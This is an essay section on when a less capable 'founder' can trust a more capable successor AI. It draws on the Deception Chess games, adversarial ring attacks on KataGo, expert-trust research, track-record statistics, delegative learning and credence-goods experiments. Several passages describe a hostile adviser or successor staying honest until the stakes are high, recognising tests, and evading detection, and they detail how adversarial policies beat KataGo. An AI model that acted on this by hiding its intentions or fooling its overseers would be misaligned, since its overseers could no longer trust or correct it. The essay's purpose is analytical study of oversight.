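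In late 2023 members of the forum LessWrong tried a version of this with human advisers. A weak player faced a computer opponent with the help of three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. The advisers could explain their suggestions but could not use engines. The organiser, who posts as Zane, also ruled out test games between the advisers, because people who ask an AI how to make a powerful successor safe could not try out the answer somewhere safe first. This left the player without a track record for the advisers, and people trust engines mostly because of their track record.

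Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, describes the first game, in which he was the honest adviser. He rated the player, Alex, at 800 to 900, the advisers at 1500 to 1600, and the opponent, the program Komodo 12, at 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, Alex alone could expect to score about 9 per cent against Komodo, and one of his advisers about 85 per cent. Alex won in two and a half hours, but at the end he was 70 per cent sure that one of the lying advisers was the honest one.

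Alex paid more attention to the moves than to the advisers. He took unanimous advice as a strong signal, avoided risky positions even when the advisers recommended them, and played many moves that he recognised as good but would not have thought of. In his experience, judging a suggestion was much easier than coming up with one. This approach worked even though he couldn't tell whom to trust, but it also made him miss good moves. When Zane proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning ending, everyone was suspicious and Alex played something else.

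The liars also helped Alex by mistake. On move 21 Zane recommended a bold queen move, and a liar who posts as aphyer thought it was the best move available. To keep Alex from playing it, aphyer invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Engine analysis later showed that the worry was correct and that the lie had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game. Aphyer had planned to be honest for most of the game and betray Alex late, but the computer's position collapsed first. He thought he would quite likely have succeeded with another fifteen moves.

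Zane organised only one more game, in which a newcomer to chess had advisers rated around 1900 on the site Chess.com. He lost. Short of time, he followed a liar's suggestion to capture a rook, which exposed his queen to capture, even though the honest adviser insisted that the move was a horrible blunder. But he was better than Alex at spotting the liars. After the game he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was a liar, and when he learned that there was a second, he correctly identified them with 90 per cent confidence. Because he could follow only a move or two ahead, the advisers had to argue from general principles, and the honest one found it hard to show that his principles applied and the others' did not.

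The newcomer had also misread the notation several times. Some readers thought this spoiled the result, since the misreadings had nothing to do with deception. Another replied that people who ask advanced AI for help will also be confused about the basics, and that a good adviser has to prevent such errors.

In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis set a related test that was open to anyone on the forum. He wrote the arguments of two "AIs", one honest and one deceptive, that disagreed about a position. One reader at first agreed with the honest AI's move, but he could not check the long line of play given to support it, began to suspect a trick, and sided with the deceptive AI. In a second position, readers could question both AIs. A player who did so became 75 per cent confident in the deceptive AI and chose its move, which turned a clear advantage into an equally clear disadvantage. Two moves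 that the player had considered without any adviser would have kept the game level, and the player admitted to having been "way overconfident".

These are a handful of games between volunteers, and the advisers were club players, much closer in strength to their listeners than an engine would be. Following the strongest adviser is enough when all of them want the listener to win, but if some may not, she has to judge the advice herself, and she is least able to check the long, exact arguments that are often the best evidence in chess. The games do give examples of this problem, which is easy to miss in ordinary engine use.

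### A superhuman program with a blind spot

An adviser can also fail without anyone intending it. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, plays far better than any human, and professionals use it to analyse their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and it could use KataGo's neural network to see how KataGo would respond.

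The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. That worked only when KataGo played without looking ahead, and a simple rule about when it could pass stopped the attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the repaired version. This second attacker won 97 per cent of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human. It won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

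The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving it nine free stones. A human professional with that head start would beat practically anyone.

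Elo ratings cannot represent this result because they place all players on a single scale, on which a program that loses to amateurs should have almost no chance against one that beats professionals. KataGo's rating accurately summarized its results against opponents who were trying to play good Go, but it did not measure how KataGo would perform against an opponent who had studied it specifically. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in three years of public use.

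KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of its games against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a later stage of that defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and trained new attackers against all three.

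| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions chosen by people | The original attacker, in every game | A new trick, in 91% of games; a larger ring, in 56% of games against deep search |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Almost all games against earlier attackers | New ring attacks, in 81% of games, or 42% against deep search |
| A different type of neural network | None | The original ring attack and variants of it |

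In the new trick, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from capturing one back. Most of the other successful attacks were new versions of the ring. To a person, these versions look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one to the next. The third defence tested whether one common type of network caused the weakness. The network type was not the cause, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs with the same problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

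Each kind of retraining did protect KataGo from the attacks it had practised against, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, adds that new attacks took more computing power to find than attacks on the undefended program. The latest version in these tests dates from May 2024, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But a Go program should have been easy to make dependable, because KataGo was far stronger than any human, the attacker could only place stones or pass, and everyone knew what the attack looked like.

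How much this weakness matters to a user depends on whether someone else is likely to exploit it. An amateur who asks KataGo to review a game between friends will seldom see a giant ring and can go on trusting it. Someone who stakes money on KataGo against a stranger has reason to ask whether the stranger has studied it. A successor that controls anything valuable would have rivals with a strong motive to search for its weaknesses.

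The ring is also an exception to the inference that a strange move by a much stronger player has a hidden merit, which worked well for Deep Blue's spectator. In the games KataGo lost, an amateur who thought "that group is about to be captured" was right about a danger the superhuman program missed.

### Do people trust stronger advisers the right amount?

Suppose an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and its user 70 per cent. If she overrules it in a random fifth of cases, she will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86 per cent of the time, which is worse than if she had always followed its advice. Overruling helps only if she can pick out cases in which she is more likely than the adviser to be right.

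Psychologists have found that people trust stronger advisers both too little and too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human, because they had seen it make mistakes and forgave a person's mistakes more readily.

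*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, reports experiments in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

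The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people an algorithm's errors, whereas people in the later experiments mostly judged the algorithm by its label. Both results count against the premise that people are somewhat reliable at choosing whom to trust. Dietvorst's participants gave up a better forecaster because of errors that any forecaster would make, and in the later experiments a label changed how much people trusted the advice.

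Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI systems working together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the human was stronger, but adding a human tended to make the results worse when the AI was stronger. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the AI systems were far weaker than today's, and the average could have shifted since. But the pattern matches the prediction from the sum above for users who can't tell when a stronger adviser is wrong.

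A weaker user could catch an error like KataGo's ring, but if she overrides her adviser whenever she sees an obvious blunder, she can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the adviser blunders once in every thousand moves and she notices every blunder, but 2 per cent of its good moves also look like blunders to her. In a thousand moves she will raise about 21 objections, and one of them will be right. At a chessboard she can test each objection by playing the disputed move against the engine, which takes a few minutes. A founder that objects to something its successor is about to do may have no way to test the objection first.

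## When a track record justifies trust

People who can't test advice before acting on it often judge it by how the adviser's earlier advice turned out. Christiano thinks people learn to trust even their own judgment this way, by observing that it has served them well. Fallenstein thought such observation couldn't settle the matter for a self-improving AI, because nobody can watch its later versions before they exist. They disagree about whether past success supports trust in situations the agent has not yet met. People face a smaller version of this question when they choose between two experts.

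### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a layperson should do when two experts contradict each other. She has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on, and no time or ability to become an expert herself. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described her trust in an expert as blind. Goldman thinks she can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another, even though she lacks the experts' own reasons for what they believe. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

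- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- how third parties rate them, including through degrees and licences
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can seldom judge two experts' arguments directly, because most of the premises are as specialised as the conclusions. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

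Counting experts helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert accepts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. A novice who starts out 50 per cent confident in the claim should become two-thirds confident on hearing that the expert accepts it. If a second, equally good expert independently accepts it too, her confidence should rise to 80 per cent. But if the others who accept it are disciples who copy the first expert's opinions whether they are right or wrong, she should stay at two-thirds, however many of them agree. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but objects that the general principle behind Goldman's argument is false and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

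Novices can often find out about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but she seems unable to check them because she doesn't know the right answers herself. His solution is that the same question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a driver who had no idea how to repair her car can tell that it now starts. If someone repeatedly gives the right answer when there were thousands of possible ones, luck is a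 poor explanation. The novice can conclude that this person knows something she doesn't, without knowing what it is. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others they have trained or assessed.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally get such records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often each expert witness has been right before.

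Most of the five kinds of evidence become weaker when the expert is a successor smarter than anyone else. Nobody is better qualified to rate it, and a thousand copies of it that agree count as one opinion. A founder can still look at results, since it can see that a bridge stands without understanding the design. But this works only for questions whose answers a less capable observer can eventually see. If a successor runs an economy for ten years, the founder will see how the economy did but may never learn whether another policy would have done better.

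### Where experience produces skill

Many professionals have long careers without finding out how good their judgments are. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask when a professional's intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people who use it well, such as the commanders of fire crews. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

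Chess meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a master practises for 10,000 hours and learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns immediately. Intensive care for newborn babies also seems to meet them. Nurses in one unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. They couldn't at first explain how, but when researchers asked about particular cases, they identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

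Professionals are less reliable when they predict how patients will fare in the long run. A review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, compared their judgments with mechanical rules, such as a formula that adds up test scores. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65, and less accurate in eight. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to weak cues rather than inept professionals. A formula gets more out of weak cues because it treats them the same way every time. Long-term political forecasting may be hopeless for everyone. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

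In an irregular environment, some people will have excellent records by luck. If 1,000 investors each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about one of them will beat it ten years in a row. Someone who searches for the investor with the best record will find that person, whose chance of beating the market the next year is still even. A record is therefore weaker evidence of skill if the trustor picked it out of many because it was good.

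An adviser can also cause the results that seem to prove him right. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease and made his predictions come true. A powerful successor would have many more ways to influence the outcomes others judge it by, whether or not it intended to.

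Even real skill may not carry over to the next task. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail, and auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule rather than the exception. Experts may not know where their skill ends, because a mistaken intuition can feel just like a correct one. Kahneman and Klein regard chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge. KataGo's defeats by the ring strategy suggest that even a superhuman record in a board game can fail to reveal an important weakness.

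### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the haulier has sent 300 lorries across the frozen lake on her guide's advice and lost none. If each crossing carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of 300 safe crossings would be about 5 per cent. At any higher risk, the chance would be even lower. Statisticians therefore put the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk at about 1 per cent.

For n trials without a failure, the bound p comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

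p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. One failure does not make the record worthless. If the haulier had lost one lorry in the 300 crossings, the bound would be about 1.6 per cent.

A founder who could accept a risk of one in 1,000 at each of ten handovers would need 3,000 clean trials to show that the risk was that low. For a chain of a billion handovers, where the acceptable risk at each is one in 100 billion, the founder would need 300 billion clean trials. At one trial a second, these would take about 9,500 years. A million copies of a program running in parallel could finish them in three and a half days, so for software the number of trials may not be the main difficulty.

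The harder requirement is that future trials resemble past ones. Suppose all 300 crossings took place in January, and a tenth of next year's crossings will be in April. The record sets no limit on the risk in April, when the ice may be melting. The haulier can conclude only that her average risk next year is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 per cent. Even 300 billion January crossings would lower that limit only to about 10 per cent. A founder that tests a successor before handing over power has a similar gap in its evidence, because the successor had no power in any of the tests.

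The haulier knows something about ice, so she would not treat the April risk as completely unknown. She could measure the ice's thickness and work out what weight it will bear. The 3/n bound is for someone who knows only the record. If she had a good understanding of why the crossings succeeded, she could be confident after three of them, and could also predict when they would start to fail. With a similar understanding of how the successor makes its decisions, such as Deep Blue's programmers had of Deep Blue, the founder would be relying on more than a track record.

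### Following several advisers at once

People can use track records without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Suppose someone makes a decision in each of T rounds after hearing from N advisers. She then sees how each adviser's suggestion would have turned out and gives it a loss from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). All advisers start with the same weight. After each round, she multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is his loss in that round and η is a fixed number that determines how quickly she reacts to errors. In the next round, she chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the advisers who suggest it.

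On average, her total loss will exceed that of the best adviser by at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If she chooses η to make this as small as possible, the bound becomes √((T/2) ln N). With ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, it is √(500 × 2.303), or about 34. Each time an adviser is completely wrong, he then loses about 13 per cent of his weight. Even a million advisers would raise the bound only to 83.

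The proof tracks the total weight of all the advisers. In any round where she is likely to go wrong, much of the weight must belong to advisers who are wrong, so the total falls sharply. But the total can never drop below the weight of the best adviser, which falls only when he makes mistakes. She therefore can't go wrong much more often than he does.

The bound holds however the outcomes arise, even if the advisers lie or work together, or if an opponent who knows her method chooses the outcomes to mislead her. But it only compares her with the best single adviser over the whole period. Suppose one adviser is right in the first 500 rounds and wrong in the next 500, while the other nine are right exactly half the time. All ten make 500 mistakes, so her bound is about 534. She may well make nearly that many, because the first adviser has almost all the weight halfway through and loses it slowly.

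The method also requires her to see what would have happened if she had followed each adviser, but a founder that installs one successor does not find out how the others would have done.

Losses must also be limited. If the worst possible loss in a round is 1,000 rather than 1, the bound rises from 34 to about 34,000. That bound is useless if only one round is that dangerous and she can lose at most 1 in each of the other 999, because her total loss can't exceed 1,999 anyway.

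Finally, she must be able to recover from her mistakes. If a decision in round ten ruins her for good, no advice can help her afterward. In every later round she then does as well as the best adviser could do in her situation, which counts as a success under the theorem.

### Losses that cannot be undone

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with traps, which are situations a learner can't recover from. She measures a learner by its regret, the difference between its expected performance and that of the best policy in the same environment. In one environment in her example, a learner earns 1 in each round as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns nothing from then on. In another environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in has to risk losing all future reward to find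 out, so no algorithm can have low regret in both.

Most earlier results avoided the problem, either by assuming that there were no traps or by taking the learner's situation as given even after it had fallen into one. Kosoy points out that algorithms of the second sort eventually fall into every trap they encounter if they work for enough different environments. That is acceptable if the training is in a simulation, but not if the learner is flying a real spaceship or performing surgery.

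Her own learner can ask for help. In each round it either acts or lets an adviser act in its place, and it sees what the adviser does. The adviser has to meet two conditions. He must never do anything that leads into a trap, and in every situation he must have at least some small chance of taking the action that is best in the long run. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. It begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it.
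2. For a number of rounds, it picks one hypothesis at random, with likelier hypotheses having a better chance, and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action according to every hypothesis on the list. If so, it acts. Otherwise it lets the adviser decide.
4. It revises its beliefs as it goes, and deletes any hypothesis that has become very improbable.

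The check in the third step relies on the adviser's caution. If he might take an action when a certain hypothesis is true, the action is safe in that case. So an action that passes the check for every hypothesis on the list is safe whichever of them is correct. There is still a small risk that the learner has already deleted the correct one.

Kosoy proves that the learner needs help less and less often as it plans further ahead. Up to constant factors, its total regret over a planning horizon of H rounds grows no faster than H^(3/4), and its requests for help grow no faster than H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the limit on requests rises about tenfold and the limit on total regret about 1,000-fold, so the limit on regret per round falls to about a tenth.

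The adviser can be much less capable than the learner and still help it learn without disaster, provided the learner is built to ask for help. Suppose the adviser has a one in ten chance of finding the best move in any position, but never makes a fatal one. His chance of playing forty best moves in a row would be one in 10⁴⁰, but a learner that relied on him only for safety could eventually do so every time.

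This is almost the reverse of the founder's problem. Kosoy's learner trusts its adviser because the theorem assumes that he is safe. The learner could not have discovered this from his record, because a fatal action would leave it no chance to learn from the mistake. A founder might act as its successor's adviser, but it would have to know which actions are safe in every situation the successor could reach, including many the founder had never met. Kosoy's proof also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions.

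### An adviser who waits for a larger prize

Economists have studied advisers like the guide who is honest about forty crossings so that the haulier will believe a lie about the forty-first. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she doesn't know, and who can show that he is reliable only through his actions. The adviser may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who would like to mislead her. An enemy also has a reason to tell the truth, because she will then believe him when it matters more. He deceives her once the stakes are high enough to justify losing her trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study sources of secret intelligence, note that in models of this kind the adviser typically builds trust before exploiting it.

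Suppose, to simplify, that the enemy loses whatever the decision-maker gains from true advice and gains whatever she loses from a lie, and that she stops listening to him as soon as she catches him lying. If she has nine decisions worth £1,000 each and then one worth £1 million, he can tell the truth nine times, losing £9,000, and then lie to gain £1 million. If all ten decisions were worth £100,000, waiting until the last one to lie would lose him £900,000 and gain him £100,000, so he would lie at once.

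In the first case, nine honest answers give her no evidence about his motives, because a friend and an enemy would both have given them. If she began by thinking there was a 10 per cent chance he was an enemy, she should still think so after any number of such answers. If an enemy would instead lie one time in five whatever the stakes, forty honest answers would lower that chance to about one in 70,000. Disciples who agree with an expert whether he is right or wrong add nothing to a novice's evidence, because their agreement is equally likely in either case.

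The 3/n bound fails here too, because it assumes that each trial carries the same risk, and this adviser chooses when to fail. If he can tell which decisions matter more, he can be honest about the lesser ones and save his lie for a more important one. A record made up only of less important decisions therefore can't rule out this strategy. A record of decisions as important as the next one is better evidence, since he has already passed up chances to gain as much by lying.

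The decision-maker can therefore protect herself to some extent by choosing what is at stake. She could begin with the largest stakes she could bear to lose, so that an enemy has less reason to wait for a bigger chance to betray her. Or she could raise the stakes gradually, so that he has to pass up larger and larger gains to keep her trust. Sobel includes a model of lending in which loans start small, and other economists have found in experiments that people start small when they can set the stakes themselves.

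Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, work out how quickly the stakes should rise in a related game. The adviser's aims are public, but the partner who acts on his information may have a hidden bias. This is closer to the position of a founder that shares what it knows with a successor and lets it act. The adviser wants each action to match the state of the world, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, while a biased partner wants the action to be b higher than the state. Each player's loss is the squared gap between the action and the one he wants, multiplied by the stakes.

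If a biased partner acts as the adviser wishes, she loses b² times the present stakes. If she acts on her bias instead, he stops informing her. In the next round she has to aim for the middle, so each outcome misses by a half and she loses a quarter of that round's stakes. She is just willing to behave well if the next stakes are 4b² times the present ones, so when b is greater than ½, the stakes should grow by that factor each round. When b is 1, they quadruple each round, and the shares of the total stakes over five rounds are about 0.3, 1.2, 4.7, 18.8 and 75 per cent.

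Raising the stakes in this way keeps the adviser and his partner cooperating, but it does not screen out every biased partner. Atakan and colleagues give an example with ten rounds in which b is 1 and the adviser initially thinks it 90 per cent likely that his partner is biased. After she behaves well for nine rounds, he still thinks it 50 per cent likely. The last round carries three-quarters of the total stakes, and a biased partner has no further reason to behave. The adviser accepts this arrangement because in this model he would rather inform a biased partner than keep silent. A founder that could be ruined in the last round might prefer not to take part.

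The decision-maker could also hide the stakes. Suppose she mixes the £1 million decision with ninety-nine dummies that look exactly like it and on which a lie costs her nothing. An enemy who picks one moment to lie has only a 1 per cent chance of picking the real decision, and she will probably catch him on a dummy. This works only if she is better at disguising the dummies than he is at recognising them, and some AI systems already notice when people are testing them.

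A founder may find it especially hard to disguise a real transfer of power, because the successor could check by trying to use the power. The founder could transfer power in instalments and watch what the successor does with each. But once the founder has handed over too much to take the power back, a hostile successor no longer has a reason to hold back, and the founder has only observed how it behaves when it has one.

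## Incentives, law and institutions as grounds for trust

Even an enemy may tell the truth while he waits for a larger prize. If the decision-maker could ensure that lying would always leave him worse off, she would not need to know what he wanted. People rely on such arrangements every day. The haulier, for example, may not care whether her guide likes her, as long as he wants to keep her business.

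In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (2002) bases his account of trust on what he calls encapsulated interest. In this account, one person trusts another when she believes that he has his own reasons to look after her interests in some matter. He values their relationship and wants it to continue, so serving her interests also serves his own.

Suppose the guide makes £100 on each crossing, and after each one there is a 95 per cent chance that the haulier will need him again. He can then expect 0.95/0.05 = 19 more crossings, worth £1,900. A competitor offers him money to send her next lorry onto bad ice. If she would certainly find out and drop him, he loses by accepting anything under £1,900. If she would find out only one time in ten, a bribe of £190 is enough to tempt him. An agent with no other reason to be honest stays honest only if

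g ≤ qL,

where g is what he gains by cheating, q is the chance that someone catches him, and L is what he loses if that happens.

An agent much more capable than the person it serves may stop meeting this condition. It can hide more of what it does, which lowers q, and it may soon need nothing she can offer or withhold, which lowers L.

### Trust or only reliance

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, predates Hardin's book but implies that relying on someone's self-interest is not trust. Anyone who relies on another person risks disappointment, but only someone who trusts risks betrayal. If the guide accepted a large enough bribe, a haulier who had counted only on his wish for more fees would have misjudged how much money it took to sway him. She would feel betrayed only if she had expected more from him than self-interest.

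According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy person clearly has to be competent and willing to do the task, but it is controversial whether she also needs a particular motive, such as caring about the person who trusts her. Laurence Becker makes a harsher version of the objection, claiming that trust of Hardin's kind is in the end no different from knowledge and power. Henry Farrell, who discusses this claim in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks Becker oversimplifies considerably.

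Someone can endorse an agent because of its self-interest or its goodwill. If trust means not wanting to modify the agent, as Demski and colleagues define it, then a haulier who relies on her guide's greed trusts him as fully as one who relies on his friendship. But the two bases lead to different predictions about what he will do unobserved. Baier starts from the fact that nobody can always guard everything she cares about. An owner can't watch her stamp collection day and night or take her rubber tree on her travels, so she has to leave them with other people. Their self-interest gives her what she wants only where she can eventually see the difference. A house-sitter who only wants a good reference can neglect the tree for three weeks and water it the day before the owner returns, while one who cares about the tree or the owner will water it throughout.

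### Trusting people and trusting systems

People have no continuing relationship with most of the strangers they depend on, such as the pilot of their plane. In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is confidence in someone's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that people will behave reliably whatever their intentions. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust. Schneier says he trusts an airline to supply well-trained, well-rested pilots more than he trusts any particular pilot, and a restaurant's health code more than its cooks.

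Social trust works on a much larger scale than interpersonal trust. A friend may deliver a parcel across town, but only an organisation can deliver millions around the world. But such systems have to follow general rules, which mostly ignore individual circumstances and can have prejudices built in. Schneier also warns against treating a company as a friend, since companies are "precisely as immoral as the law and their reputations let them get away with". He expects people to make the same mistake with AI systems that talk like friends but serve the companies behind them.

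In a later column, also titled *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) repeats two requirements for laws meant to make AI trustworthy. Someone must be able to recognise when an AI system or its maker breaks them (q in the formula), and the penalties must be large enough to change behaviour (L). He adds that people sometimes have to entrust themselves to a powerful body, such as the local police, because they have no alternative. This does not count as endorsement, since endorsement requires being able to alter or replace the agent.

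### Buying what you cannot judge

A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell that her car now starts, but not whether it needed the new gearbox she has just paid for. Economists call a service like this repair a credence good, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Because the seller both diagnoses the problem and fixes it, he can cheat by doing too little (undertreatment), doing more than necessary (overtreatment), or charging for work he hasn't done (overcharging).

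Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, collect signs that this happens. A US Department of Transportation survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. In Switzerland, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. In Japan, where many doctors sell the drugs they prescribe, their prescribing responded to the profit on each drug even after the researcher adjusted for patients' health.

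Field studies like these rarely show which remedy works, because several conditions usually change together. Dulleck and colleagues therefore built an artificial market with 936 students. Each group of eight had four sellers and four customers, who traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer's problem was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller learned which. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only a minor problem, while a major treatment cost 6 points and cured either. A cure was worth 10 points to the customer. The seller posted a price for each treatment before the customer decided whether to trade. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

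With no safeguards, a purely selfish seller gives everyone the minor treatment and charges the major price. The customer is cured half the time, which is worth 5 on average. Since prices are whole numbers and she gets 1.6 by not trading, she will pay at most 3. The seller would then earn 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than he gets by not trading. If everyone is selfish and knows it, there should be no trade.

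Dulleck and colleagues varied four conditions, in all 16 combinations:

- Liability: the seller had to provide a treatment that cured the problem.
- Verifiability: the seller could charge only for the treatment he actually gave.
- Reputation: customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they couldn't see how other customers had fared.
- Competition: customers could choose among the four sellers after seeing their prices.

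Standard theory implies that liability or verifiability alone should be enough. With verifiability, for example, a seller who charges 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one makes a profit of 4 either way, so he has nothing to gain by giving the wrong one. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

| Rule for sellers | No reputation or competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
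|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Without liability, reputation or competition, sellers gave the inadequate treatment to more than half of the customers with serious problems. Customers earned an average of about 1 point per round, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

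Reputation and competition made customers more willing to trade without making sellers much more honest. When neither liability nor verifiability applied, adding reputation and competition raised the share of customers who traded from 45 to 85 per cent. But the rate of undertreatment was 64 per cent, compared with 53 per cent without them, and the market was no more efficient. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that letting sellers build a reputation may even make customers too trusting. These customers could also learn little from past results, because anyone with a minor problem was cured whether the seller was honest or not.

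Verifiability failed for a different reason. Only about 4 per cent of the price pairs that sellers posted gave them the same profit on both treatments, and even under those prices, 40 per cent of customers with minor problems got the major treatment. The most common of these pairs was 4 and 8, which left the seller with 2 points either way. A customer with a minor problem would keep 6 points if she got the minor treatment and 2 if she got the major one. Dulleck and colleagues think that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers and chose the major treatment to make their earnings equal. When a seller earns the same from both treatments, even a mild wish to help or harm the customer can decide which one he chooses. If a founder arranged for its successor to gain the same whether or not it served the founder, the founder would likewise depend on the successor's other wishes.

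Some of those wishes were good. With no safeguards, 27 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although they could have earned more by cheating, with no risk of punishment. A customer who met one of these sellers was safe for a reason that Hardin's account leaves out, but she couldn't have identified him in advance.

The results for liability depend on perfect enforcement. The computer gave sellers no way to undertreat a customer, so no judge had to detect undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose outside the laboratory. A court often can't measure whether a treatment worked, since nobody can prove that a pain has gone, and the result may also depend on what the patient did. Liability can also give doctors a reason to overtreat when the diagnosis is uncertain and patients can sue for too little treatment. The experiment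 shows how valuable reliable enforcement would be, but not how to get it when the judge understands the work less well than the seller does.

### How estate agents sell their own houses

An agent can also serve a client badly without breaking any rule. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared the houses that estate agents sold for clients with those they sold for themselves. The data covered about 98,000 sales in the suburbs of Chicago, including roughly 3,300 in which an agent owned the house, according to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* After allowing for location, condition and other recorded features, Levitt and Syverson found that the agents' own houses sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

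The agent's commission explains why. After paying his firm, he keeps about 1.5 per cent of the price. An extra 3.7 per cent on a $300,000 house is $11,100, but he gets only about $167 of it. If waiting for a better offer costs him $200 in time and advertising, he gains more by persuading the client to accept the current one. When he sells his own house, he keeps nearly all of the $11,100, so he waits. Levitt and Syverson also found larger distortions where agents had a greater information advantage.

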